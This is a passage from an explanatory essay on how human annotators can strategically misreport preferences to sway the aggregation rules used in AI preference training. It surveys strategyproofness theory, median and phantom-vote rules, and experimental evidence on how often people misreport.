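| Annotator 1, claimed reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2, true reward | 0.5 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the lowest reward is 0.5 for a and 0.375 for b, so maximin picks a. After the lie, the lowest reward for a is 0, so maximin picks b and annotator 1 gets 0.75. If the policy can mix answers, maximin gives b only 57% of the time, but annotator 1 still gains, with an average reward of 0.64.

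Maximising the average reward isn't strategyproof either. In another example, one annotator claims a strong preference for a feature that nobody cares about, including the annotator. This changes the chosen answer to one that is worth almost nothing to anyone. The example works because the other annotators' preferences are so weak that together they barely match the largest claim one person is allowed to make.

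When the other annotators care more than the one who misreports, the average is much harder to manipulate than the minimum. Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1, and 99 annotators give rewards of 1 to a and 0 to b. The last annotator's true rewards are 0.9 for a and 1 for b. If this person reports −1 for a instead, a still wins under the average, by 0.98 to 0.01. The minimum would pick a if everyone were honest, but with this false report it picks b, by 0 to −1.

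Ordinary pooling takes more people to manipulate. In the earlier Borda count example, 60% of annotators preferred X, but Y won because everyone ranked Y's near-copy, Z, just below Y. If slightly more than 20% of all annotators, all of them supporters of X, falsely claim to prefer Z to Y, X wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves a more reassuring result for annotators who always choose the same way on a given pair, and so can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly. Under the paper's assumptions, pooled training with such annotators approaches a strategyproof rule. But X's supporters in the Borda example also lie only about which answer they prefer, so the guarantee evidently doesn't extend to people who care only about which answer comes first.

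Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best achievable average reward. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. With three or more possible outcomes, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must always follow one fixed voter. A rule that may use chance can also draw a voter at random or restrict the choice to a fixed pair of options.

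Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite response, which they value at 1. They all value the same compromise at 0.99 and everything else at 0. Choosing the compromise gives an average value of 0.99, while following any one annotator gives 0.1. Following an annotator drawn at random for each prompt, which earlier looked like a way to guarantee minorities a share, is strategyproof, but it also gives an average of only 0.1 here.

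To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their method estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature of an answer, then takes the median for each feature. If three annotators weight brevity at −1, 0.2 and 0.5, the median is 0.2, and it stays 0.2 even if the third annotator claims 100. The method allows for estimation error by choosing the policy with the best worst-case value over all plausible medians.

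The guarantee needs the developer to be able to set every feature independently, so that any degree of brevity can go with any degree of detail. Real answers don't allow that. An annotator's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator, provided that those comparisons cover every policy a lie might lead to. With d features, the bound on the loss in average reward is roughly

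√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The second term grows with the number of annotators. Keeping it constant when going from 10 annotators to 100 would take 100 times as many comparisons from each annotator.

The first term is too optimistic. The proof relies on a lemma that the median of people's weights approaches their average as more people take part, which is false when opinions are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 1.2 but a median loss of 1, however many students take part. The median is hard to manipulate by lying because it doesn't depend on how far anyone is from the middle, but this also means it doesn't reflect how much a minority has at stake. The paper reports no experiments.

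If annotators state probabilities, there is another way around the impossibility theorem. Combining citizens' proposals for dividing a fixed budget is the same mathematical problem. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) explains that truthful rules without a dictator exist if each person wants to minimize the sum of absolute differences between the result and their own proposal. These rules add artificial "phantom" votes and take medians. For two options, *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) proves that they are the only truthful rules that are continuous and treat people and options equally.

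With five annotators, for instance, a developer could add phantom votes at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% and take the median of all eleven votes. If four annotators state 0% and one states 100%, the result is 20%, the same as the average. If four state 20% and one states 60%, the result is also 20%, and the one annotator can't raise it by stating a higher number. So this rule can give a minority its proportional share when opinions are extreme, but it doesn't favour the worst-off.

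### How often people misreport

Nobody appears to have measured how often preference annotators lie to steer a language model. The closest evidence comes from people who were training other systems or voting in laboratory experiments.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people use a music player. Participants who were told that the algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that it used listening time. Participants also behaved differently when they expected personal recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour to steer recommendations outside the study, and some said they ignore content they like so that they don't get too much of it. But these people were trying to influence their own recommendations, not to outweigh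 other people's preferences.

People may change their answers for unselfish reasons. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants changed their decisions to teach the AI habits they wanted it to have. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to WashU's own account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

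*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports the experiment closest to Park and colleagues' example. Groups of five divided a budget among three projects. When the result was the average of their proposals, people exaggerated to the extremes wherever the best strategy was easy to see. They were honest more often when the result was the median for each project, rescaled to fit the budget, though still less often than theory suggested.

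Voters can exploit that rescaling in the same way as the minimum rule. In one of the paper's examples, a voter who wants a split of (20, 20, 60) would get (12.5, 12.5, 75) by proposing it honestly, but gets (20, 20, 60) by proposing (35, 35, 30). Two of the four set-ups in the experiment offered such an opportunity, but no participant managed to use it.

Precise lies of this kind are therefore probably rare, and crude exaggeration is probably common. Under the minimum rule, crude exaggeration can backfire on someone with moderate views. The annotator who wanted 60% and stated 99% got 95%, which is further from 60% than the honest result of 33%. Someone who wants one answer to win outright doesn't face this risk. Even if only 1% of annotators want that, a pool of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, which is enough to skew the result under the minimum rule.
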